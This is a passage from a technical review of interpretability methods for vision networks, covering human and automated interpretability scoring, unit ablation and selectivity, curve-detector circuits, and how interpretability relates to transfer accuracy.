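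s = 0.5 · p/p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels have values below the mean, and someone clicks on a dog's ear, where the feature's value is higher than at 94% of the pixels. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.90. A click at the 35% mark would score 0.25. If the feature were active in a smaller area, with 90% of the pixels below the mean, a click at the 94% mark would score only 0.70, because its rank would be only slightly above that of the mean.

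Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level because it corresponds to the mean activation. But someone who clicked on random pixels would usually score less, averaging 0.25 · p_μ + 0.75 · (1 − p_μ), which is 0.40 for the first heatmap and 0.30 for the second. So 0.5 is a common reference point rather than the score expected from guessing. People who guess also don't click at random. They may click on the most prominent object, which could work well for many features. A tester could measure this by showing people the explanation of a different feature and recording where they click.

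The heatmaps are estimates. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, the models' scores fell by 6 to 14 points. The order of the six models stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

In the second task, people write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues score the descriptions in two ways:

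- Plausibility is how well the description fits small crops around the most active point in each of the nine photographs, according to CLIP. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with crops from other features averaged 0.19.
- Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a language model that compares sentences.

People can agree on a wrong description. If a feature responds to collars and everyone writes "dog", agreement is high, and plausibility may be fairly high too because the crops show parts of dogs. In this task, unlike the clicking task, people never have to predict anything about a new picture. Confidence can't replace either score, because people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for clicking and agreement.

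Across the six models, success at clicking correlated strongly with plausibility (r = 0.84) and agreement (r = 0.82). Colin and colleagues suggest that future studies may need only one of the two tasks. This is sensible for comparing whole models, although six models are few for estimating a correlation. The two tasks can give different results for individual features, since a feature may be easy to point to but hard to put into words.

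### Predicting people's answers automatically

Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks cost at least $12,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Let S(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and a set of reference pictures E. For the strongest references E⁺ and the weakest E⁻, the program calculates

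Δ(q) = S(q, E⁺) − S(q, E⁻)

for each query, and estimates the probability of a correct choice as

P = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where q⁺ is the strongly activating query and q⁻ the weakly activating one. A unit's score is the average of P over 20 pairs of queries. The only adjustable number is α, which they fitted to human answers for 5% of the units in the earlier study. They report α = 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 could never produce scores near 0.99, so they presumably divided by it, which makes the multiplier about 6.

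Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongest references and 0.30 to the weakest, while q⁻ has 0.25 and 0.45. The difference in brackets is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50, and with α = 6 the probability is 0.95.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel first compared these scores with the human ones. The correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for individual units. Each unit's human score comes from only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that the resulting noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82.

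They then used the automatic scores to predict how people would do on untested units. For each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and showed them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the automatic scores and people's performance was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the predictions were made before the participants answered.

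Both checks show that the program predicts how people do in the forced-choice task, including when they succeed by elimination. The formula gives a higher probability when q⁻ resembles the weakest references more than q⁺ does. In the example, if the strongest references are uninformative and both queries have a similarity of 0.40 to them, the difference in brackets is (0.40 − 0.30) − (0.40 − 0.45) = 0.15, and the probability is still 0.71. The automatic scores therefore have the same problem that Colin and colleagues found with human scores.

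Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, including many transformers. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly all models, so most of the differences between models came from the worst units. In the models with the most variation, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5.

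Scores were high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and fell again in the last tenth. Wider convolutional and linear layers had higher scores. This would fit the superposition hypothesis, since a layer with more units can represent more features without sharing units between them. But width often increases with depth, so this is weak evidence for superposition. An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between units and directions from sparse autoencoders.

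They also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. Even before training, the score was above the chance level of 0.5, apparently because the random units depended heavily on colour, so a score above 0.5 is not evidence that a unit has learned anything.

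*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clearly a feature's example pictures share a theme and whether they contain several themes. It checks such measures against human perception in user studies.

### Choosing features, answers and a baseline

Anyone who tests people has to decide whether to collect many answers about a few features or few answers about many. For the average score of a network, more features are better. With n features and m answers for each, the variance of the estimated average is

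σ_f²/n + σ_a²/(n · m)

where σ_f is the spread of the features' true scores and σ_a is the noise in a single answer. If the budget allows 900 answers, n · m is fixed and only the first term can shrink. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on average and σ_f is 0.1. Thirty answers for each of 30 features give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, while one answer for each of 900 features gives 1.3.

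Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a pilot with 80 units of DINOv2. The average score over random subsets of 30 units had a standard deviation of 0.014. When they kept all 80 units but used only one picture and three answers for each, the standard deviation was 0.028. For subsets of 60 units it was only 0.006, but this understates the variation because subsets that large share most of their units. If a model's other units vary as much as these, the average over a fresh sample of 60 would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

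Drawing conclusions about a particular unit requires many more answers. After 30 answers, the measured score of a unit with a true score of 80% still has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to reliably distinguish it from a unit at 70%.

The choice of features also matters. Zimmermann and colleagues picked a random layer and then a random unit from it, which gives a general picture of the network. In their main study, Colin and colleagues used the three directions that mattered most to the model's prediction for each of 559 photographs. That sample is more relevant to understanding the model's decisions, but it leaves out features that rarely affect them.

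*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. In the forced-choice task, "without it" could mean no reference pictures, which gives close to 50%, or uninformative strongest pictures beside the real weakest ones, which gave 60% for ResNet-50. The first baseline counts success by elimination as part of the explanation's usefulness, while the second excludes it. Comparisons between networks should use the second baseline, measured separately for each network. For a new way of synthesising pictures, the relevant baseline is people's accuracy with ordinary photographs. Showing that training made a network's units understandable also requires scores for the same architecture before training.

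## Testing what units do in the computation

A unit can respond to dogs in every picture and still have no influence on the network's answer. The next layer may give it weights close to zero, or two later units may pass on its signal with opposite signs and cancel it out. Neither a high IoU nor accurate predictions by people would reveal this, because both compare the unit only with the picture. Freiesleben's second condition is that removing or manipulating the unit changes the concept's role in the predictions. To test this, a researcher has to intervene in the network or work out from the weights what later layers do with the unit.

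### Switching units off

The usual intervention is ablation. The experimenter measures a trained network's accuracy on held-out images, fixes one unit's activation at a constant value across its whole feature map, and measures the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is the measure of the unit's importance. The experimenter leaves the other weights unchanged, because retraining would let other units compensate.

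The constant is usually zero or the unit's average activation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that using the average did more damage than using zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though the average gives the next layer a typical amount of input. A possible reason is that many units are inactive most of the time. If a unit has an activation of 10 for 5% of pictures and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.5, and fixing it there sends the next layer a false signal for 95% of the pictures.

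A direction can be ablated too. If x is the vector of activations at one position and d is a direction of length 1, the experimenter replaces x with

x′ = x − (x · d) d

which removes everything that lies along d and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. For a single unit, this is the same as setting it to zero.

Removing one unit at a time can make important units look unimportant when they duplicate each other. Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 4 for dogs and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "dog" if their sum is more than 3. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 4 for dogs, so the network still answers "dog", but removing both leaves a sum of 0, and it no longer does.

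| Removed | Unit A | Unit B | Sum | Answer for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 | dog |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | dog |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | dog |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | not a dog |

If several units detect dogs, removing them one at a time can make each look useless, even though the network can't recognise dogs without at least one of them. Cumulative ablation guards against this mistake by removing more and more units and recording the accuracy after each step.

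The choice of accuracy measure also matters. If a network distinguishes 365 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on one class and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 50/365 ≈ 0.14 points. An experimenter who looks only at overall accuracy would conclude that the unit hardly matters.

### Class selectivity and overall importance

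Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are more important than others. For each unit, they calculated the average activation for every class and then the selectivity index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class with the strongest response and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

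A unit can be easy to interpret and still have a low class selectivity index. For example, CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit with an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle would be easy to understand, but its μ_rest would be 5/9 and its index would be only 0.29.

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by how much the loss, the error that training minimises, rose on test pictures. In the digit network, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective units were less important (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers, and there was no relation in later layers. Removing selective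 units from the ResNet-50 was no more harmful than removing others. The results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units that distinguish several classes.

They suggest that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying these units may be a misleading way to understand it. They also note that the result may not apply to concept detectors, because they measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as textures or parts.

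Averaging over classes could explain much of this in the ResNet-50. A unit that matters for only one of 1,000 classes can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so it would look unimportant even if that class depended on it heavily. This explanation is weaker for CIFAR-10, where losing a whole class lowers overall accuracy by up to ten points. Duplication is more plausible there, because the last three layers have 512 units each for only ten classes.

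### Networks that memorise their labels

The same researchers used cumulative ablation to compare networks that learn a rule with networks that memorise. They trained networks on pictures with some or all of the labels shuffled, then removed units in random order, only from the last three layers in the convolutional networks. Networks can't generalise from random labels, so the researchers measured accuracy on the training pictures, which began near 100% for every network. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than those trained on true labels, although the curves did not always follow the exact proportion of shuffled labels.

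Adding random noise to all units at once had a similar effect in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, so the fragility is not limited to the directions of single units. Morcos and colleagues' explanation is that memorising many unrelated labels uses more of the network's capacity than learning a rule, so a random disturbance is more likely to disrupt something the network needs.

The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

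Morcos and colleagues describe fragile networks as relying more on "single directions", but their experiments measure how many units a network can lose before it fails. A memorising network could fail early even if no single unit mattered much. For example, in digit networks trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, removing up to that share of units did little harm, but beyond it networks trained on random labels failed much faster than those trained on true labels. A network can withstand dropout if it has just enough copies of what it uses.

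### Damage to individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring how much removing units lowered accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places365. One conv5 unit in the Places365 AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

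For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because the worst of 365 changes will usually be a loss even if the unit has no special role. Suppose removing a unit changes 16 of the 200 test answers in each class, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. The net change in a class would then have a standard deviation of four pictures, or 2 points, and the largest loss among 365 classes would typically be about 6 points. A loss of 50 points is far larger than that, but a loss of 10 is weaker evidence of a special role than it seems.

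As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, set one rotated axis to zero and reversed the rotation. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit. Chance affects both figures, so the difference is good evidence that units are more specialised than arbitrary directions.

Selectivity also predicted a unit's importance to individual classes. Removing a more selective unit did more damage to the worst-hit class, although it tended to do less damage overall. This confirms the earlier finding and largely removes the reason for thinking selective units are useless. A unit's IoU with its best concept predicted the damage to the worst-hit class less well than selectivity did, perhaps because many classes share the same concepts.

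Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. They trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 units of two others. Using a unit's IoU scores for all concepts, the classifier predicted the right class for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Using class selectivity, it was right for 38.1%. They say the concept scores did best, but the gap is only three units out of 512. More importantly, a description of what a unit responds to carries information about what the network uses it for, though the predicted class was wrong for most units.

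Removing a group of units lowers accuracy more than removing a single unit. Removing the five most important units for a class, chosen one after another, lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Dropout can spread this information across units. When Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with 50% dropout in conv5, removing any one conv5 unit reduced accuracy much less on the class it affected most. The layer also had far fewer concept detectors, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Ablating single units in such a network would make the layer's information look unimportant when it is duplicated or spread over many units.

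### The units behind one scene

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether a small group of units can account for a whole class. They used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For the class "ski resort", they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on training pictures, then removed groups of units and tested the network on other pictures. Testing on the same pictures would exaggerate the damage, because some units may rank highly partly by luck.

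The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ski resort accuracy below is for distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
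| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. The network therefore depends on 20 units, 4% of the layer, for nearly all of its ability to recognise ski resorts, and those units are almost sufficient on their own. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

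Bau and colleagues also found that units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoU scores than units important to one class or none. This makes sense for concepts such as trees, which occur in many scenes. It is also a reason not to equate interpretable units with class-selective ones.

They chose the ski-resort units by the damage from removing them and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains fit a ski resort, but a reader could also have found an explanation for many other lists. Their experiment on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a convolutional network that produces pictures instead of classifying them, is a stronger test because they used the labels to predict the effect in advance. In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by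 trees fell by 53.3%, and the buildings remained, including walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The same door units produced different doors, or none, depending on the surroundings, which shows that later layers determine how the signal is used.

### Training without selective units

All these experiments remove units from a network that learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, instead controlled selectivity during training. They subtracted a term from the usual classification loss:

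loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity index)

Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer, whose units must be selective for classes. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks, each starting from different random weights.

Without the extra term, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was back to about its original level, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy further. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 gained no accuracy, but it could lose more than half of its selectivity without becoming less accurate, and about 95% of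 it with a 2% loss in accuracy. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about 1% in accuracy when selectivity fell to a tenth of its original level.

Rewarding selectivity was harmful from the smallest amount they tried. With α = 5, the ResNet-18's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

A network might avoid the penalty by moving class information from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that most of the selectivity was removed. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where object detectors are most common. In those layers, the penalty may only have made the same information harder to find in single units.

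Ablation tests whether a trained network uses a unit, while penalised training tests whether a network has to learn units of that kind. A network can depend heavily on its bed unit even if another network, trained differently, recognises bedrooms equally well without one. Only the first network's own dependence matters for explaining its decisions. Penalised training showed that a network can be accurate without much selectivity for classes, so selective units and high accuracy need not go together. Neither result establishes whether networks need units that detect concepts, because the penalty acted on selectivity for classes, and a detector for wheels or fur can serve many classes.

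In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe an experiment that would test features directly. If a network needs its curve units, removing them should reduce accuracy on pictures with round objects, and removing the most selective units should reduce it most. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a curve direction that mixes several units should reduce accuracy more than removing any one of them.

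### Reading the weights of curve detectors

Ablation measures a unit's effect but does not show how the network produces or uses the unit's activation. To find out, researchers examine the weights that connect the unit to others. A group of connected units whose joint function they can explain is called a circuit. The best-known example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve-detecting units in layer mixed3b. Each unit's activation declines gradually as a curve turns away from the unit's preferred orientation, and together the ten cover all orientations. According to the paper, brightness, texture and colour do not affect the units' responses, and the units are active at only 10% of positions.

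Curves are a good test case because one can work out what weights a curve detector should have. Suppose the layer below has units for lines that rise to the right, lines that fall to the right and horizontal lines. A detector for arches could have a weight of 1 for rising lines on its left, horizontal lines in the middle and falling lines on its right. It could have a weight of −1 for falling lines on its left and rising lines on its right. An arch then gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a straight horizontal line gives 1. A bowl, or upside-down arch, gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. Someone who found these weights in a trained network could predict the unit's behaviour without running it on any images.

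Olah and colleagues combine several lines of evidence, which a set of notes on their article, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, lists as follows:

- Synthesised pictures for the units show curves.
- The photographs that activate them contain curves in the expected orientation.
- They respond to artificial drawings of curves.
- When a curve rotates, one unit stops responding and the unit for the next orientation starts.
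- The weights from the previous layer look like a procedure for detecting curves.
- Units in later layers that need curves, such as those for circles, take input from them.
- A circuit with weights set by hand behaves very similarly.

The first four kinds of evidence concern only what the units respond to, although passing the rotation test by accident is much harder than matching a few photographs by accident. The evidence from weights bears on the computation. It can also contradict the other evidence. If the photographs showed curves but the weights favoured a particular texture, one of the two interpretations would have to be wrong.

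Writing a circuit by hand is the most demanding test, because it requires choosing a value for every weight. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-written circuit whose responses to synthetic curves approximated those of the learned units. This supports the paper's account of how the weights detect curves. However, synthetic curves are simpler than photographs and may not reveal everything a learned unit does. A stricter version of the test replaces the learned units in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and measures how much of the accuracy lost by ablating the learned units this restores.

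A later study by Gorton found curve directions in mixed3b beyond those of the ten units. If the layers that follow use these additional directions, switching off the ten units would leave some information about curves in place. Polysemantic units, whose weights are ambiguous, are a more general obstacle to testing what units do.

### Tracing features through a ResNet-50

For this reason, newer methods trace directions instead of units between layers. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) did so for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They took the activation vector at one position in every layer for each of 50,000 pictures, favouring positions that contributed most to the network's answer. They grouped each layer's vectors into eight times as many clusters as the layer has units, and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They then approximated a picture's activations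 in an earlier layer as a sum of a few of these directions, ran the approximation through the network to a later layer, and calculated how much each earlier direction contributed to a later one.

The contribution comes from integrated gradients. If u is the amount of an earlier direction, X is the full set of amounts and S measures how well the result matches the later direction, then

contribution of u = u · ∫₀¹ ∂S(αX)/∂u dα

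The method scales all amounts up together from zero, averages the effect of a small change in u along the way, and multiplies that average by u. Suppose S is the product of two amounts, 2 and 1, so that S = 2. The average effect is 0.5 for the first amount and 1 for the second, so each gets a contribution of 1. Ablation would assign the full 2 to each, since removing either reduces the product to zero.

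To check these contributions, Kim and colleagues removed the earlier directions in order of their calculated importance and recorded how quickly the match with the later direction fell. They also started with none of the earlier directions and added them in the same order. Across 100 ImageNet pictures, integrated gradients gave the fastest fall and rise among the methods they compared. When they added directions, the match sometimes rose above its normal level because the directions that reduce it were still missing.

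This method intervenes in the network itself, but it starts from an approximation of the activations. In the layers where they report the error, the clusters left roughly 13% to 47% of the squared length of the activation vectors unexplained, and the check can't detect a route through the missing part. They preferred clusters to sparse autoencoders because the autoencoders were less accurate in most layers. In six of the eight layers, though, the autoencoder's error was larger than the activation vector itself, which is worse than always predicting zero. Those autoencoders probably needed better training, so the comparison is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

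Kim and colleagues used the resulting graph to examine a photograph of a tiger cat that the network had labelled a boxer dog. One route led from the lower half of the picture through striped fur to "tiger cat", and another from the upper half through dog-like features to "boxer". They offer this diagnosis as a qualitative example. One could test it by removing the dog-like directions and checking whether the answer changes to "tiger cat".

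## Comparing interpretability with transfer accuracy

Someone who wants to recognise bird species from a few thousand photographs will usually start with a network trained on ImageNet. Units that matter for one task may be useless for another, so they need to know how well the network's representation suits birds. If networks that transfer well also had units that people could understand, one measurement could stand in for the other. The studies disagree about whether they do, partly because they define both interpretability and transfer accuracy differently.

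### Two ways to reuse a network

When the network is frozen and only a linear classifier is trained, transfer accuracy depends on the features the layer already provides. In fine-tuning, the experimenter instead replaces the last layer or layers and continues training the whole network on the new images. Fine-tuning can overfit if the new dataset is small. It also changes the representation, so high accuracy afterwards doesn't show that the original features suited the new task.

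Pre-trained weights may also help for reasons unrelated to what the features mean. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the improvement to steadier training, because gradients vary less in size when training starts from pre-trained weights. They also find that transfer depends on how similar the pre-training and target tasks are in their images and labels.

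### Why copied layers lose accuracy

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured transfer layer by layer. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained a network similar to AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added untrained layers on top and trained those on B. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from the network trained on B, so that the task stayed the same.

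The control separates two causes of loss:

base − transfer = (base − control) + (control − transfer)

Suppose the original network for B has an accuracy of 62%, the control 59% and the transfer network 57%. Of the five percentage points the transfer network loses, three come from cutting a trained network in two and two from using features learned on other classes. Cutting can lower accuracy because units in neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, which Yosinski and colleagues call co-adaptation, and new upper layers trained on their own may not recover that fit.

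| Layers copied and frozen | Control | Transfer | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no loss | almost no loss | none |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss | co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | largest loss | clear loss | co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | almost no loss | clear loss | features specific to A |

In the five convolutional layers, cutting the network caused most of the loss in accuracy, and overly specialised units caused little of it. This matters for interpretability because object detectors are most common in the fifth layer. Each half of ImageNet contained about six or seven of the 13 cat-like classes, so a detector for fur or cat faces would have been useful in both.

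Transfer reduced accuracy more when the tasks were less similar. When Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 natural ones in the other, the loss reached 25% by the last copied layer, compared with 8% for the random halves. The transferred features were still much better than random filters, which left accuracy near chance once three or more layers were random.

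Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss and produced a small gain. On average, these networks were 1.6 percentage points more accurate than ones trained only on B, and those with at least five copied layers were 2.1 points more accurate. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because controls fine-tuned for as long did not show it. Each network took 9.5 days to train, so there are few results for any one layer.

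This experiment measures how general a layer is, not how useful it is by itself. Transferring the first-layer filters doesn't reduce accuracy here because seven trainable layers follow them. A linear classifier placed on the first layer could use only edges and patches of colour.

### More object detectors, higher transfer accuracy

Zhou and colleagues compared transfer accuracy with the number of object detectors. They fed three new datasets through each network and trained a linear support vector machine on the activations of the last convolutional layer. Two of the datasets, indoor67 and sun397, consist of scenes, and the third, caltech256, consists of objects.

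Networks with more distinct object detectors tended to have higher accuracy on all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training tasks that produce more concept detectors may also produce better features for other tasks.

However, their networks form two clusters. Those trained with human labels have many object detectors and high accuracy, while the self-supervised ones, trained without human labels, have few detectors and low accuracy. Two such clusters can produce a strong correlation even if the measures are unrelated within each cluster. For example, if the clusters are equally large and their averages lie four within-cluster standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation across all networks would be 0.8.

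The groups also differ in architecture. All but one of the 12 self-supervised networks are versions of AlexNet, while the supervised group includes ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161. Deeper and wider networks may have both more detectors and higher accuracy without one causing the other. Comparing supervised networks of one architecture would be more informative, but would include only a few networks.

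Among the supervised networks, ResNet-152 is also a clear exception. The version trained on ImageNet had the best features for object pictures, although the version trained on Places365 had more object detectors. More generally, networks did better on scenes when trained on Places and on objects when trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on both the number of detectors and how well they capture what matters in the new dataset. For example, detectors for stoves and sinks are of little use for telling dog breeds apart.

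The rotation experiment shows that transfer accuracy does not strictly depend on interpretability, since a randomly rotated layer supports the same linear classifiers with far fewer detectors. The correlation between the two must therefore come from how networks are trained.

One self-supervised network learned to add colour to grey pictures, and almost none of its units detected colours, since its input had none. Another learned to predict the sounds that accompany a video frame, and it had some detectors for objects and parts. Recognising people and cars would help to predict sounds, while recognising textures may be enough to colour a picture. Zhou and colleagues infer that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its training task. If so, detectors should predict transfer accuracy best when the new task needs the same concepts.

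### Units that change during fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues also followed individual conv5 units while fine-tuning one AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365 and another from Places365 to ImageNet. In the first network, 139 of the 256 units (54%) had the same label at the end as at the start, and in the second, 135 (53%) did.

Many of the other units changed to something that looks similar. One unit went from white dogs to waterfalls, and two others went from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in Places classes such as pasture and corral. For the 117 units that changed in the network moved to Places, Zhou and colleagues sorted the old and new concepts by what they had in common:

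| Shared property | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Fine-tuning therefore seems to adapt existing units more often than it replaces them. But people can usually find some resemblance between two sets of pictures, and a comparison with randomly paired units would show how many matches to expect by chance. It is also unclear how much of the change is due to the new task, because even a small shift can change a unit's label when two concepts have nearly the same IoU. Continuing to train a network on its original dataset, as in Yosinski and colleagues' control, would show how many labels change without a new task.

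Two networks, one fine-tuned on Places and the other on ImageNet, ended with almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, but reached it faster. The number of distinct object detectors fell and then rose in the first network, and fell slowly in the second. So accuracy after fine-tuning gives little indication of how many detectors remain or what they detect.

### Nine networks and ImageNet accuracy

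Detector counts depend on Broden's vocabulary, so people's answers are a useful check on whether the same pattern holds. The nine networks in Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice study have ImageNet accuracies of about 60% to 85%. Seven are convolutional, including GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt, and two are vision transformers. Most were trained on the ImageNet task, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about transfer.

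People shown photographs scored around 80% on average for every network, regardless of its ImageNet accuracy. Scores for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly lower than for GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People shown synthesised pictures, which the study used only for the convolutional networks, tended to score lower on networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Researchers had refined the synthesis method mainly on GoogLeNet, which might explain part of this decline, even though Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's settings for each network.

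More training data did not raise the average either. The study compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's roughly one million pictures with one trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and made the same comparison for a vision transformer. In both networks trained on captioned pictures, later layers were easier to understand than earlier ones, and the trend was much weaker in the ImageNet versions. For anyone who reuses only the last layer, that layer's score is therefore more useful than the network average, which can hide a difference there.

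The flat result for photographs doesn't show that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated, because success by elimination varies between networks and could hide differences of a few points in either direction.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues' tasks avoid elimination, but their study includes no convolutional networks. It compares two vision transformers trained with labels, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, to four foundation models, which are trained on broad collections of pictures for reuse in many tasks. Of these four, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on pictures with captions.

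| Model | Clicking on the feature | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on every measure, although they have higher ImageNet accuracy. Colin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between these scores and three measures of performance: accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, accuracy at outlining objects and regions in ADE20K, and success at grouping the parts of an image that belong to one object. The last row of the table is for locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's activation is in one area.

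| | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability and performance are largely independent. None of the correlations with performance is statistically significant, but with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to reach significance. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54, which includes both a strong trade-off and a moderate positive relation. If the true correlation were −0.6, only about one in five studies of this size would detect it.

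All three interpretability scores correlate negatively with both ImageNet accuracy and segmentation. These six correlations are not six separate pieces of evidence for a trade-off, because the scores are closely related to each other and come from the same six models.

The correlations with locality are significant. For a heatmap with n pixel values x, Colin and colleagues calculate

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

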